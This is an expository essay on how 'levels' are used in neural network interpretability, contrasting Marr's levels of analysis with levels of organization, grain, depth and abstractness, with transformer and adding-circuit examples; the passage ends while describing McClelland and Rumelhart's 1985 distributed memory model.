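# Levels of analysis and levels of granularity in neural network interpretability

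## Marr's three levels of analysis and the parts of a transformer

Neural network interpretability is the attempt to find out what trained networks learn and why they behave as they do. Engineers design a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its parameters, and no engineer decides what any one of a large language model's billions of parameters is for. Much current work is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

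Interpretability researchers often describe a network at a higher or lower "level", which can refer to either the kind of question they ask about the network or the size of the pieces they divide it into. They can ask what the network computes, by what steps, or which of its numbers carry out those steps. These three kinds of question are levels of analysis, a term that goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr. The size of the pieces is the grain of the description, so an account in terms of neurons has a finer grain than one in terms of layers. Parts ranked by what contains what (neuron, layer, network) form levels of organization. Levels of analysis and grain are easy to confuse because researchers can switch to larger pieces while asking the same question, and the switch can look like progress even when it does nothing to answer that question.

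### Marr's cash register

Marr studied human vision at MIT in the 1970s. He came to think that neither descriptions of neurons nor computer programs that imitated parts of vision gave an account of the task itself, independent of the machinery that performs it. Marr (1982) illustrated such an account with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level covers "what the device does and why". A cash register adds. Addition maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7, and its properties don't depend on how the numbers are written. The "why" is the reason a register should add prices when it could in principle multiply them. Marr's answer is that addition fits the rules shoppers already accept about bills.

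- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying the something: a + 0 = a.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference: a + b = b + a.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference: (a + b) + c = a + (b + c).
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves the customer having spent nothing: a + (−a) = 0.

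Multiplication breaks the first rule, since a loaf bought together with nothing would be free. The four rules do not strictly define addition, although Marr claims they do. A register that rolled over from 99.99 to 0.00 would obey all four. A fifth rule, that a one-cent item always raises the bill by one cent, excludes the rollover and leaves addition as the only possible function for prices in whole cents. Marr's argument has the same form with this rule added. Facts about shopping, which lie outside the machine, explain why addition is the right function for the machine to compute.

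Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, observe that most commentators discuss only the "what" of the computational level and leave out the "why". They show what this omits with an example from the control of eye movements. A group of neurons in the brainstem receives signals for the eye's velocity and sends out signals for its position. The "what" is that the neurons integrate velocity over time. The "why" is that the position of a real eye is itself the integral of its velocity, so a system that integrates will put the eye in the right place. Recordings from the neurons might reveal the integration, but explaining why it suits the job requires facts about the eye. This is one of several readings of Marr. Some philosophers think the computational level merely states the phenomenon that the other two levels explain, in which case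 "it adds" would be a complete computational-level description of the cash register.

The algorithmic level concerns how the device adds, which includes both how it represents numbers and the procedure it uses. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each system makes some facts explicit and obscures others. It is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten when it is written in Arabic numerals, and whether it is a power of two when it is written in binary. The procedure depends on the representation. To add 5 to 37 in Arabic numerals, one adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1 to get 42. This method does not work with Roman numerals. Even for Arabic numerals there are several procedures, some faster and some more tolerant of errors.

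The implementational level concerns the physical parts that hold the numerals and carry out the rule. In Marr's cash register, these are wires and transistors. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, retells the example with digits stored either as positions on a ten-notch metal wheel or as electrical states in digital circuits. A child who adds on paper from right to left, carrying where necessary, may follow the same algorithm as the register, but without wires or transistors.

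Marr held that the three levels constrain one another only loosely, so some phenomena call for an explanation at only one or two of them. The afterimage that follows a stare at a light bulb is explained mostly by the physical mechanism of the eye. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, needs an explanation that mentions the two three-dimensional shapes that fit the drawing equally well. Marr's levels do not correspond to sizes, and Bechtel and Shagrir accordingly insist that they are "levels of analysis, not levels of organization". One can ask what a whole cash register computes, and why, and ask the same about the small mechanism inside it that handles the carry.

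### How a transformer produces its next word

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers set for that token during training. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

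This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each part of the network computes a vector from the stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier parts have added. Researchers say that a part "reads from" and "writes to" the stream. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. The parts are arranged in successive layers, and a typical layer consists of several attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

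Attention heads move information between positions. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the head adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ is how much position $i$ draws on position $j$, which can be $i$ itself or any earlier position. The head calculates these weights from the stream with two matrices, and two others, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine which information it copies and in what form that information arrives. The positions a head copies from are therefore determined separately from the information it copies. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal meaning after attention brings in information from an earlier "baseball".

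An MLP works on each position separately. It usually has about four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Each neuron multiplies the entries of the stream by its own input weights, sums the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, which in the simplest case turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector of output weights by its activation and adds the result to the stream.

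After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the network turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. To write a longer text, the software appends a chosen token to the input and runs the network again. The matrices and the neurons' input and output vectors are weights, which stay the same for every input after training. Activations are the values the network computes for each input, such as the state of the stream, the output of a head, or the activation of a neuron.

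Marr's levels fit a transformer once we decide what counts as the implementational level. Keller and Eisenmann take the physical substrate of a language model to be computer hardware, which people understand well down to the logic gates. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) instead places the implementational level in the network's weights and units. This is the better choice for interpretability, because a model's behavior can change completely with its weights but barely changes with the chip it runs on.

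An algorithmic-level account of how a particular network completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" has to state what the network's vectors represent and which steps lead from them to "Rome". The transformer's code, including the formula above, does not provide this, because it could be the same for a network trained on French novels and one trained on chess games.

At the computational level, a language model's most obvious task is predicting the next token, which its developers trained it to do. Because training shaped the model for this task, it should do better when the correct answer is itself a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought not to matter. Ku and colleagues report a test of this prediction on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when it was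 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. The prediction required no knowledge of the network's internals, and the result does not show the steps by which GPT-4 counts.

### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers look inside a network for features and circuits, as well as the parts that its designers put there. A feature is a direction in the space of a network's activations that researchers take to stand for some property of the input or output, such as "this text is in French". Features need not line up with neurons, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties. A circuit is a set of components or features, together with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Components are the parts that the architecture fixes, from single weights to neurons, heads, layers and modules such as an MLP. The term "circuit"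 originally referred to connections between features, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traces its spread to connections between the outputs of components such as heads.

Researchers test whether a component matters by intervening on it. In an ablation, they replace the component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and run the network again. If the behaviour gets worse, the component was contributing to it.

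In activation patching, the researcher stores an activation from a run on one input and uses it to replace the corresponding activation during a run on another input. If the output shifts towards the first input's output, the stored activation carried information that distinguishes the two inputs.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" as other names for patching. The choice of ablation also affects the result. Replacing a component's activation with zero may give it a value it never takes in normal use, so the damage partly reflects an unnatural state of the network. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding circuits, reports several complementary checks instead of a single score because the choice of ablation can even reverse the ranking of competing methods.

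*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people without a background in machine learning run patching experiments. In its example, the source prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", yields "Rome". Copying the residual stream at the token "Tower" in layer 20 into the same layer of the target run changes the prediction to "Paris", so the activation is sufficient, in that context, to change the answer. The tool also converts the stored activation directly into vocabulary scores, as if layer 20 were the last, and "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. These scores are only a rough guide to what later layers will use. The patch by itself does not show whether the activation carries the city, the country, or only the identity of the landmark, from which later layers derive the rest. It is an example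 of localisation, which shows that a part matters causally for a behaviour but not what the part does.

### From neurons to attention heads

Suppose a researcher wants to explain how a network completes the sentence about the Colosseum. She ablates neurons one at a time and finds several hundred whose removal makes "Rome" less likely. The list is too long to make sense of, so she turns to attention heads and finds that patching one head at the last position of the sentence accounts for most of the effect.

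A researcher who moves from studying neurons to studying attention heads is working with larger parts. She also has one item to report instead of hundreds, which is convenient. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the residual stream has 768 entries and each head works in a space of 64 dimensions. A neuron in that model has 1,536 input and output weights, while a head has 196,608 weights in its four matrices, or 128 times as many. Heads and neurons sit side by side in a layer, so a head is not a bundle of neurons, and *Weight Patching* (2026) uses both as its basic units.

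She cannot yet say what the head computes, or by what steps the network gets from "Colosseum" to "Rome". The head may copy the name of the city from the earlier position. It may copy the country, and a later MLP may supply the capital. Or it may pass on the identity of the landmark, and later layers may find the city. A patch from the Eiffel Tower sentence would produce "Paris" in all three cases. A patch from a sentence about a landmark in Lyon would begin to distinguish them, since a head that passes on only the country should still lead to "Paris". To design that experiment, she has to propose what the head's output represents, and she could have made the same kind of proposal about her neurons.

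## Five meanings of "higher level" for a neural network

A researcher might say she has gone up a level when she moves from neurons to attention heads, from layer 2 to layer 20, or from looking for a feature that represents an edge in a photograph to looking for one that represents a dog. If she has worked out an algorithm and now asks what function it computes, she is going up a level in Marr's sense. Each case ranks different things by a different rule, and what holds for one ranking need not hold for another.

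In *Levels* (2015), the philosopher Carl Craver offers three questions for identifying which ranking a speaker has in mind: what kinds of item the speaker is ranking, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items on the same level. In an American high school, the items are students, a student a year ahead is higher, and two third-year students are on the same level. For some uses of "level", the third question has no good answer. For neural networks, the answers to these questions distinguish five meanings of "higher level".

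| Meaning | Items ranked | What makes one item higher | What puts two items on the same level | Transformer example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of analysis (Marr) | Accounts of one system | The lower account explains how the system does what the higher one describes | They answer the same kind of question | "It names the city where a landmark stands" is above "it finds the country, then supplies the capital" |
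| Level of organization | Parts of the network | The higher part contains the lower one, which contributes to what it does | No full answer; at the least, neither contains the other | An MLP is above each of its own neurons |
| Grain | Descriptions of one network | The higher description uses fewer and larger pieces | Their pieces are of similar size | A description by layers is above a description by heads and MLPs |
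| Depth of processing | Stages of a computation | The higher stage comes later and works on the results of the lower one | Neither works on the other's results | Layer 20 is above layer 2; two heads in one layer are level |
| Abstractness of content | What features stand for | The higher content survives more changes in the surface of the input | No settled rule | "This text is in French" is above "this token is 'le'" |

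### Parts of a network and descriptions of it

Level of organization and grain are the hardest two to keep apart, because describing a network in smaller pieces means describing its parts. Povich and Craver (2017), in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, separate them by noting that a diagram of a mechanism above its parts shows two relations. One holds between the whole and each single part. The other holds between the whole and all its parts working together, which are the same object under two descriptions. They use "mechanistic level" only for the first relation. In the smallest GPT-2, each MLP has 3,072 neurons. Any one of them is at a lower mechanistic level than the MLP, but the 3,072 together are the MLP, so listing them all only describes it at a finer grain.

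The same model has 12 layers. A description could treat each layer as one piece, or divide the layers into 144 heads and 12 MLPs, for a total of 156 pieces. Dividing the MLPs into neurons as well gives 37,008 pieces. Each step divides some of the pieces further, so the grain becomes finer while the object being described stays the same.

One component can also be larger than another without containing it. An attention head is much larger than a neuron but contains no neurons, and a neuron in layer 3 is far smaller than the MLP in layer 10 but is not part of it. Craver makes the same point with animals: a puffin's heart is smaller than an elephant, but that does not put it at a lower level of the elephant. He concludes that levels of organization are local, ordering only the parts of one particular whole, and that there is no general "level of cells" across all of nature.

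Craver, too, thinks containment is not enough. A part belongs to a mechanism only if it contributes to what the mechanism does. He imagines Eric, a pool player on a championship team. Eric's hair is part of Eric but plays no role in the team's victory, whereas the muscles that move his cue do. Similarly, a neuron can be inside a layer without being a working part of the mechanism that completes a given sentence. Ablation is the obvious test, but it can miss working parts. Povich and Craver point out that a mechanism may have redundant parts, and changing one of them may not change the behaviour. A neuron may therefore contribute to the behaviour even if removing it does no damage, because another neuron does the same work.

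Craver also distinguishes mechanisms from wholes that are just the sum of their parts. The mass of a sand pile is, for practical purposes, the sum of the masses of its grains, and stirring the pile does not change it. What a mechanism does depends on how its parts interact. A transformer contains both kinds of whole. An MLP adds up its neurons' contributions, so setting one neuron's activation to zero removes exactly that neuron's contribution from the MLP's output. The network as a whole is not additive, because later layers compute nonlinear functions of earlier layers' outputs. Ablating two neurons in layer 5 changes that MLP's output by the sum of their separate effects, but it may change the probability of "Rome" by much more or much less than the sum of their separate effects on that probability.

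### Why Marr's levels are not levels of mechanisms

Craver reads Marr's levels as levels of realization. The hardware realizes the algorithm, and the algorithm, in the right context, realizes the computation. On most accounts of realization, the same object has both the realizing property and the realized one, and the realized property cannot change unless the realizing one does. For example, an adding machine that follows the carrying rule is thereby adding.

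Craver distinguishes Marr's levels from levels of mechanisms for several reasons. The computational, algorithmic and hardware accounts all describe the whole system, whereas moving down a level in a mechanism means moving from the whole to something inside it. The algorithm is neither located inside the computation nor an early stage of it. The distinction still holds in a transformer, although "inside" there refers more to architecture than to space, since the software may store a neuron's weights anywhere in memory. A neuron's weights are some of the MLP's weights, but the rule "find the country, then supply the capital" is not a part of the function "name the city".

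The two orderings also differ in how the higher item depends on the lower. An algorithm cannot change while its whole implementation and context stay fixed, but a whole can change while one of its parts stays fixed. Craver's example is the kidney, which helps the body keep the concentration of its blood steady. The kidney's contribution could stay the same while the result differed because of another organ. Similarly, a head may keep copying the same information from "Colosseum" while a change to a later MLP turns the answer from "Rome" into "Italy".

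Wholes can also do things that none of their parts can do. For example, two toothpicks, one laid across the other, make a catapult, though neither is a catapult alone. Realization adds no powers in this way, because whatever the adding machine does by adding, it does by following its rule.

The phrase "in the right context" matters because the same algorithm can compute different functions in different contexts. Craver notes that a subtraction algorithm can implement division, because the logarithm of a quotient is the difference of two logarithms. Suppose a network takes in 3 and 1 and produces 2. If these numbers stand for themselves, the network has subtracted, but if they are base-10 logarithms, it has divided 1,000 by 10 to get 100. The steps and weights are the same in both cases, but the computational-level description differs. Inspecting larger or smaller pieces of the network would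 not show which description is right, because that depends on what the inputs and outputs stand for outside the network.

### Depth and abstractness

Depth of processing ranks stages by what feeds into what. In the brain, visual signals pass through area V1 before they reach area MT, and neuroscientists call MT a higher area. Povich and Craver observe that MT lies downstream of V1 and is not part of it. This relation is causal, unlike the orderings discussed so far. Activation patching can show that a change in layer 2 caused a change in layer 20, but it would be odd to say that an algorithm caused the function it computes.

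In a transformer, even depth does not quite match causal order, because attention never draws on later positions in the text. The residual stream at layer 20 above the third token is deeper than the stream at layer 2 above the seventh token, but nothing at the seventh token can affect it. Two activations can therefore be 18 layers apart without either being downstream of the other.

Craver distinguishes depth from levels of control, where one item ranks above another if it directs it, as a major directs a corporal. In a single forward pass of a transformer, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so a part that regulated another would have to come before it. The regulating part would then be higher in control but lower in depth.

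Abstractness of content is the meaning of "higher level" that people most often confuse with depth. Image classifiers give them some reason to, since early layers often respond to edges, later ones often respond to whole objects, and the last layer has to produce a category such as "dog". The greater abstractness of "dog" is better explained by how much the picture can change while the feature stays active than by how many pictures contain dogs, since nearly every picture contains edges. A feature for "dog" stays active when the dog moves, turns round or is replaced by another breed, whereas a feature for an edge at one spot stops responding when the camera shifts slightly. This rule orders "dog" and "edge" but doesn't clearly order "dog" and "French", so the table has no rule for putting contents on the same level.

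The vocabulary makes the merger easier. Craver mentions the psychologists Craik and Lockhart, who used the term "levels of processing" in their work on memory. They defined depth of processing by how much it deals with meaning, so their ranking sounds like an order of stages but is partly an order of contents.

The architecture of a transformer is enough to show that abstractness does not follow from size or depth.

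- A single neuron can respond to an abstract property. Its input weights can pick out any direction that earlier layers write to the residual stream. If one of those directions stands for "this text is in French", a neuron with matching weights will fire on French text. The neuron is one of the smallest pieces in the usual descriptions of the network, and its content is more abstract than the identity of any one French word.
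- A very large part can do something simple. The table that assigns a starting vector to each token, often called the embedding layer, has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. That is about 38.6 million numbers, more than five times as many as in one of the layers above it. All it does is look up a row.
- A late layer can carry concrete content. The stream that leaves the last layer has to give the right score to each token in the vocabulary. It must distinguish "Rome" with a capital letter from "rome" without one, although the two mean the same thing. Traces of the original token can also persist in the stream to the end.

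Unlike an image classifier, which outputs a category, a language model outputs a particular piece of text, and its last layers have to prepare that text. A researcher who assumes that content grows more abstract with every layer will wrongly look for the most general features in the last layers.

### Eronen's doubt about shared levels

The table only partly answers what puts two parts of a network on the same level of organization. Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, argues that no good answer exists. He criticizes the theory of levels of mechanisms that Craver and William Bechtel developed, which he considers the best available. Craver had earlier proposed that two working parts of one mechanism are on the same level if neither is part of the other.

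Suppose a layer has an attention head and an MLP, and that the head, the MLP and one neuron in the MLP all contribute to completing the sentence about the Colosseum. The head is on the same level as the MLP because neither contains the other, and it is on the same level as the neuron for the same reason. If two things on the same level as a third must be on the same level as each other, then the MLP and the neuron are on the same level. But they can't be, because the neuron is part of the MLP. One could reject that rule, but Eronen replies that the head would still be on the same level as the MLP, the neuron and anything smaller inside the neuron, which he finds absurd.

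The rule can be tightened to count only direct parts, that is, working parts that are not inside any other working part. The head and the MLP then share a level as direct parts of the layer, and the neuron is one level below. Eronen objects that the tighter rule separates things that belong together. Rods and cones, the light-sensitive cells of the eye, contain the same kind of sodium channel, but a channel in a rod and a channel in a cone are never on the same level because they are direct parts of different cells. In a transformer, the neurons of layers 5 and 6 would not share a level either, although they are the same kind of thing and the layer 5 neurons feed the layer 6 neurons. The smallest GPT-2 would have 12 separate groups of neurons instead of a single neuron level.

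Eronen also doubts that scientists need the notion of levels. In ten years of the *Journal of Neuroscience*, the phrase "cellular level" appeared in 572 of roughly 16,500 articles, or under 3.5 per cent. This is weak evidence, since writers can rely on the idea without using the phrase, but it counts against the claim that talk of levels is everywhere in neuroscience.

Eronen proposes replacing levels of organization with two simpler notions, composition and scale. Composition is the relation between a whole and its parts. A scale orders things by a measurable quantity, such as size or speed, and is continuous. Direct parts of the same whole can differ greatly in scale. For example, the direct parts of a rod cell's light-detecting mechanism range from an entire section of the cell to single sodium ions. The difference is smaller in a transformer layer, where the MLP of the smallest GPT-2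 has 24 times as many weights as one attention head. Eronen calls his view deflationary because it lets people keep saying "level", provided they mean only composition or scale.

Craver responds by dropping the demand for a rule for when two things share a level. In his 2015 paper, levels of mechanisms determine when two things are on different levels, and being on the same level has no significance of its own. Eronen objects that an account in which things can differ in level but never share one does not resemble any notion of level in science or philosophy. Povich and Craver present their account as what remains of the ordinary concept without its faulty assumptions. *Defending Levels* (2022), a conference abstract, calls the wish to abolish levels "an over-reaction to a real problem" and recommends keeping levels of organization, Marr's levels and size scales apart.

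Both sides of the dispute accept that wholes have parts, and neither believes that the world comes in uniform layers of cells, molecules and so on. For transformers, a practical answer is to use "a neuron-level explanation" to mean an explanation whose pieces are neurons. This specifies the grain of the description without requiring any special relation between the neurons of layer 5 and those of layer 6. Eronen's criticism does not affect Marr's levels, because two accounts share a level of analysis when they answer the same kind of question, whatever the size of the things they mention.

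### Levels of abstraction in interpretability

Interpretability researchers have noticed the ambiguity. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) use Marr's levels to organise the field. Within the implementational level, they describe "levels of abstraction", such as neurons, circuits and modules. In a footnote, they call these "orthogonal" and warn against equating them with Marr's levels or with levels of physical organization, by which they mean scale in space and time.

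The footnote's warning is right if "orthogonal" means that a place in one ranking doesn't determine a place in another, but too strong if it means that the rankings are unrelated. Containment and size are related because, as Craver notes, a part can't be larger than the whole it belongs to. The examples in the main text also make the confusion that the footnote warns against more likely, since neurons are smaller than modules.

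Vilas and colleagues give one example that is independent of size. Some researchers looked for meaningful representations in single neurons because earlier studies had found them there. Later work suggested that the meaningful units might be directions in activation space, and Vilas and colleagues call this a switch in the level of abstraction. We can ask, as Craver does, what would make the directions higher than the neurons. The activations of an MLP with 3,072 neurons form a space with 3,072 dimensions, and each neuron is a direction along one axis of that space. Replacing the neurons with another set of 3,072 perpendicular directions changes every piece of the description but not the number of pieces. The new directions do not contain the neurons, come after them or describe the layer more coarsely. They may be more abstract than the neurons, or only easier to understand, depending on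 what they represent.

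## Choosing the question and choosing the size of the parts

A researcher who switches from studying neurons to studying directions in activation space still has to decide what to ask about them. McClamrock argues that choosing the question and choosing the size of the parts are separate decisions, and that Marr's scheme hides this. His argument has four premises.

1. One way to redescribe a system is to divide it into smaller or larger parts.
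2. Another way is to switch between what a part is like in itself and what it does for the system around it.
3. Either change can happen without the other.
4. Each step down through Marr's levels makes both changes at once.

If all four are true, a step between Marr's levels combines two changes that need not go together.

A computer program can be described in larger or smaller parts. In Lisp, a high-level programming language, a single instruction fetches the first item on a list. A description in terms of the processor's own instructions replaces that fetch with several smaller operations. The Lisp program doesn't specify these operations, and the same program could run on a machine with a completely different design.

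McClamrock illustrates the other kind of change with a carburettor, the device that mixes air and fuel in older car engines. The same air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Someone who examined only the valve could describe its shape and the air that flows through it, but could not tell which it was. Similarly, a processor instruction that stores a number in memory may set the carry digit for an addition at one place in a program and add a letter to a line of text at another. McClamrock calls descriptions like "choke" and "sets the carry digit" functional, and descriptions of the valve or the instruction by itself local.

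### Machine code and assembly language

McClamrock compares machine code with assembly language to show that one of the two changes can happen without the other. Machine code is the sequence of numbers that a processor runs. Assembly language translates it, almost number for number, into a notation that programmers find easier to read. On the 6502, the processor in the Apple II computer, the number 76 is an instruction to jump to another place in the program. It is also the standard code for the capital letter L. Machine code has 76 in both cases, whereas an assembly listing can have "JMP" for the instruction and "L" for the letter. The assembly listing describes each number by its role in the program, but it doesn't divide the program into larger or smaller pieces.

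Conversely, translating Lisp into assembly language turns one instruction into several, so the pieces get smaller. Both descriptions still give the role of each piece.

In Marr's cash register example, each move down a level changes both the question and the size of the parts. Moving from addition to an algorithm that works through columns of digits splits one act into several and replaces numbers with the digits that represent them. Moving from the algorithm to its implementation breaks the algorithm's single steps into smaller operations and replaces descriptions of symbols with descriptions of wheels or circuits. McClamrock adds that the implementation need not be physical, since a program can run on a simulated computer, which is itself a program.

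The assembly example is less decisive than he suggests. "JMP" gives the role of a number, but an assembly listing does not show what the whole program computes or why anyone would want it, so switching from machine code to assembly does not reach Marr's computational level. The store instruction is a better example, because "it sets the carry digit" explains what the instruction is for in a program that adds, while the part being explained is still a single instruction.

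Whether a description counts as functional also depends on what one compares it with. "Get the first item on the list" is a functional description of several processor instructions, which might serve a different purpose in another program. Compared with "get the name of the student with the highest midterm score", it is local, because it leaves out what the list contains.

McClamrock concludes that the number of levels of organization is an empirical matter for each system. If Marr's three levels were a count of levels of organization, no thinking system could have levels nested within levels, and McClamrock sees no reason to believe this about the brain. At each level of organization, a researcher can ask about the structure itself, what its parts contribute to the whole system, and how the system carries out the operations that the structure treats as basic. These questions correspond to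 Marr's algorithmic, computational and implementational levels, respectively. The match with the computational level is loose, since Marr also wanted to know why the function suits the world outside the system.

### An adding circuit at three sizes

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini makes a similar case in a blog post, *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*. A computer contains processors, which contain units for arithmetic and memory, which contain logic circuits, which contain logic gates. He writes that at any of these levels one can ask what the system computes, what its algorithm is, and how the parts implement it.

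An adding circuit can serve as a test. Suppose it adds two eight-digit binary numbers and consists only of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

| Part | What it computes, and why | By what steps | What carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit adder | The sum of two numbers from 0 to 255, because the program needs totals | It adds column by column from the right and passes each carry to the left | Eight one-column adders |
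| One-column adder | The sum of three binary digits, because a column can receive a carry as well as its own two digits | It adds the two digits, then adds the carry to the result | Nine NAND gates |
| NAND gate | 0 when both inputs are 1, otherwise 1, because designers can build every other logical operation from this one | A single step | Four transistors |

The whole circuit can be described as one adder, eight one-column adders, 72 gates or 288 transistors. Each row applies all three of Marr's questions to a part of a different size, and the part described in the right-hand column of one row is the subject of the next. What counts as implementation therefore depends on which part we start with. A one-column adder is an implementational detail to someone studying the whole circuit, but it has a task and a procedure of its own that can be studied separately.

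The table also shows a limit to Piccinini's claim. The three questions can be asked about parts of any size, but the answers aren't always interesting. For example, a NAND gate's algorithm has no intermediate steps to describe.

Piccinini makes the claim about algorithms only for computers. He thinks one can ask what a part of the brain does and how the brain implements it at the level of systems, areas, networks or neurons. He leaves out the algorithm because he thinks whether the brain computes at all is a separate question. This caution matters less for a transformer, because its architecture defines every component by a formula. Every head and neuron computes some function, though that function may have no short description.

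Piccinini calls Marr's distinction "a mess" and accuses him of "two-levelism", the philosopher William Lycan's term for the view that explanations of the mind come at just two levels, one cognitive and one neural. In Piccinini's reading, Marr's computational level adds a description of the task but still leaves only one level for the algorithm and one for the brain. Basileios Kroustallis replied in a comment on the post that Marr also distinguished lower and higher stages within the neural account, from single neurons up to areas of the brain. All of these would be implementational in Marr's sense. If Kroustallis is right, Marr never claimed that brains have three levels of organization, and the criticism applies to people who read him that way.

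Bechtel and Shagrir, who insist that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, argue that the algorithmic level is about how a mechanism's parts are organized, and that parts of very different kinds can be organized in the same way. This is a reason not to tie the algorithmic level to parts of any particular size. One example is double-negative feedback, in which X and Y suppress each other to form a switch. When Y is active, it keeps X off until X receives a strong signal. X then suppresses Y, so X stays on even if the signal weakens, and turns off only when the signal falls well below the level needed to turn it on.

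Researchers found this pattern in networks of genes and used computer models to show that it works as a switch under a wide range of conditions. Their result does not depend on what X and Y are made of. Neuroscientists do the same kind of analysis with whole brain regions as the units. One common pattern has a hub region linked to two others, and models indicate that it helps distant regions synchronise their activity without delay.

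Genes and brain regions differ greatly in size, so these cases are good evidence that researchers can study organization at any size. They are weaker evidence about algorithms in Marr's sense, which operate on representations. Bechtel and Shagrir acknowledge that a pair of genes may not seem to represent anything, but respond that molecular biologists increasingly describe such circuits as carrying information the cell must process.

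### Where one choice limits the other

McClamrock qualifies the premise that either change can happen without the other. He grants that a task and a procedure for performing it differ in grain. "Add 37 and 5" is one act, while the usual procedure of adding and carrying takes several. Describing how a system does something requires breaking the act into smaller ones, unless the system does it in a single step, as a NAND gate does. Apart from such cases, a researcher who moves from the computational to the algorithmic level has to describe the activity at a finer grain.

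Describing the steps an MLP carries out requires dividing it into finer parts, but dividing it is not enough to describe them. A researcher can divide an MLP into neurons and list every weight without knowing what the neurons' activations represent or which steps they carry out together.

Even where McClamrock's concession holds, dividing a procedure into more steps does not always mean dividing the machine into more parts, so the number of steps does not determine how many parts to look for. The designer of the eight-digit adder could use a single one-column adder that works through the columns in turn and keeps the carry in a memory cell. Several early computers added numbers this way. The procedure still has eight steps, but one part performs all of them.

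McClamrock also concedes that not every combination is possible. Starting from an algorithm, a researcher could describe smaller parts, describe larger parts, add context or remove it. With the algorithm itself, these four moves would seem to give five perspectives rather than three, but he explains why two of the moves are not available on their own.

He says that removing context without describing smaller parts is impossible, because an algorithm describes symbols only by their form and so includes no meaning to remove. This follows from his definition of an algorithm, but most algorithmic accounts of neural networks don't fit that definition. For example, "this head copies the name of the country" mentions what the head's output stands for. A researcher can remove that and say only that the head adds a certain vector to the residual stream, and she is still describing one head. This resembles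 the step from assembly language back to machine code, which McClamrock uses to show that context and grain can change separately.

Moving to larger parts without adding context is harder to dismiss. McClamrock says the usual order of research discourages it, because we need to know what the parts do before we can tell which belong together. He gives the example of someone who believes the heart's purpose is to make noise. That person would study how the chambers resonate and what sounds the valves make, and would overlook what matters for pumping blood.

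Interpretability researchers group a transformer's parts before knowing what they do, because the architecture already divides the model into heads and layers. For example, they can group neurons by layer. But the designers chose these divisions before training, and training could give one head several functions or spread one function over several heads. The groups may therefore not be useful for explaining the model's behaviour.

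The choice of question and the choice of grain are only partly independent. The question can rule out some grains and make others unpromising, but it usually leaves several open, and the grain does not determine the question at all. A researcher has to state both to say what kind of account she is giving.

Findings at one level of analysis can also be evidence at another. Piccinini thinks algorithm and implementation can't be neatly separated, because not every algorithm runs on every machine, so finding out which steps a system takes requires facts about its parts. Bechtel and Shagrir agree that the available components can rule out an algorithm, and add that knowing the algorithm can guide the search for the components. But they think the questions are still distinct. A detective can use a train timetable to work out who committed a murder, but who did it and when the train left are different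 questions.

### Broadbent's objection to distributed memory

Neural network researchers were already arguing about levels in 1985. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) presented a neural network as a model of human memory. Psychologists disagreed about whether people store a general idea of a category or records of particular examples. Posner and Keele had found that, under some conditions, people classify a category's prototype, its most typical member, more accurately than the examples they saw. Other experiments showed that people are also sensitive to the details of particular examples.

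The model consists of units organised into modules. Each unit has an activation between −1 and +1, and a weighted connection to every other unit in its module. The net input to unit $i$ is

$$n_i = e_i + \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\, a_j ,$$

where $e_i$ is the input from outside the module, $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from $j$ to $i$. A positive net input pushes the unit's activation towards +1 and a negative one pushes it towards −1, while a decay term pulls it back towards zero. The simulation repeats this for 50 cycles, by which time the pattern of activation has settled. It then changes the weights so that part of the pattern will tend to bring back the rest.

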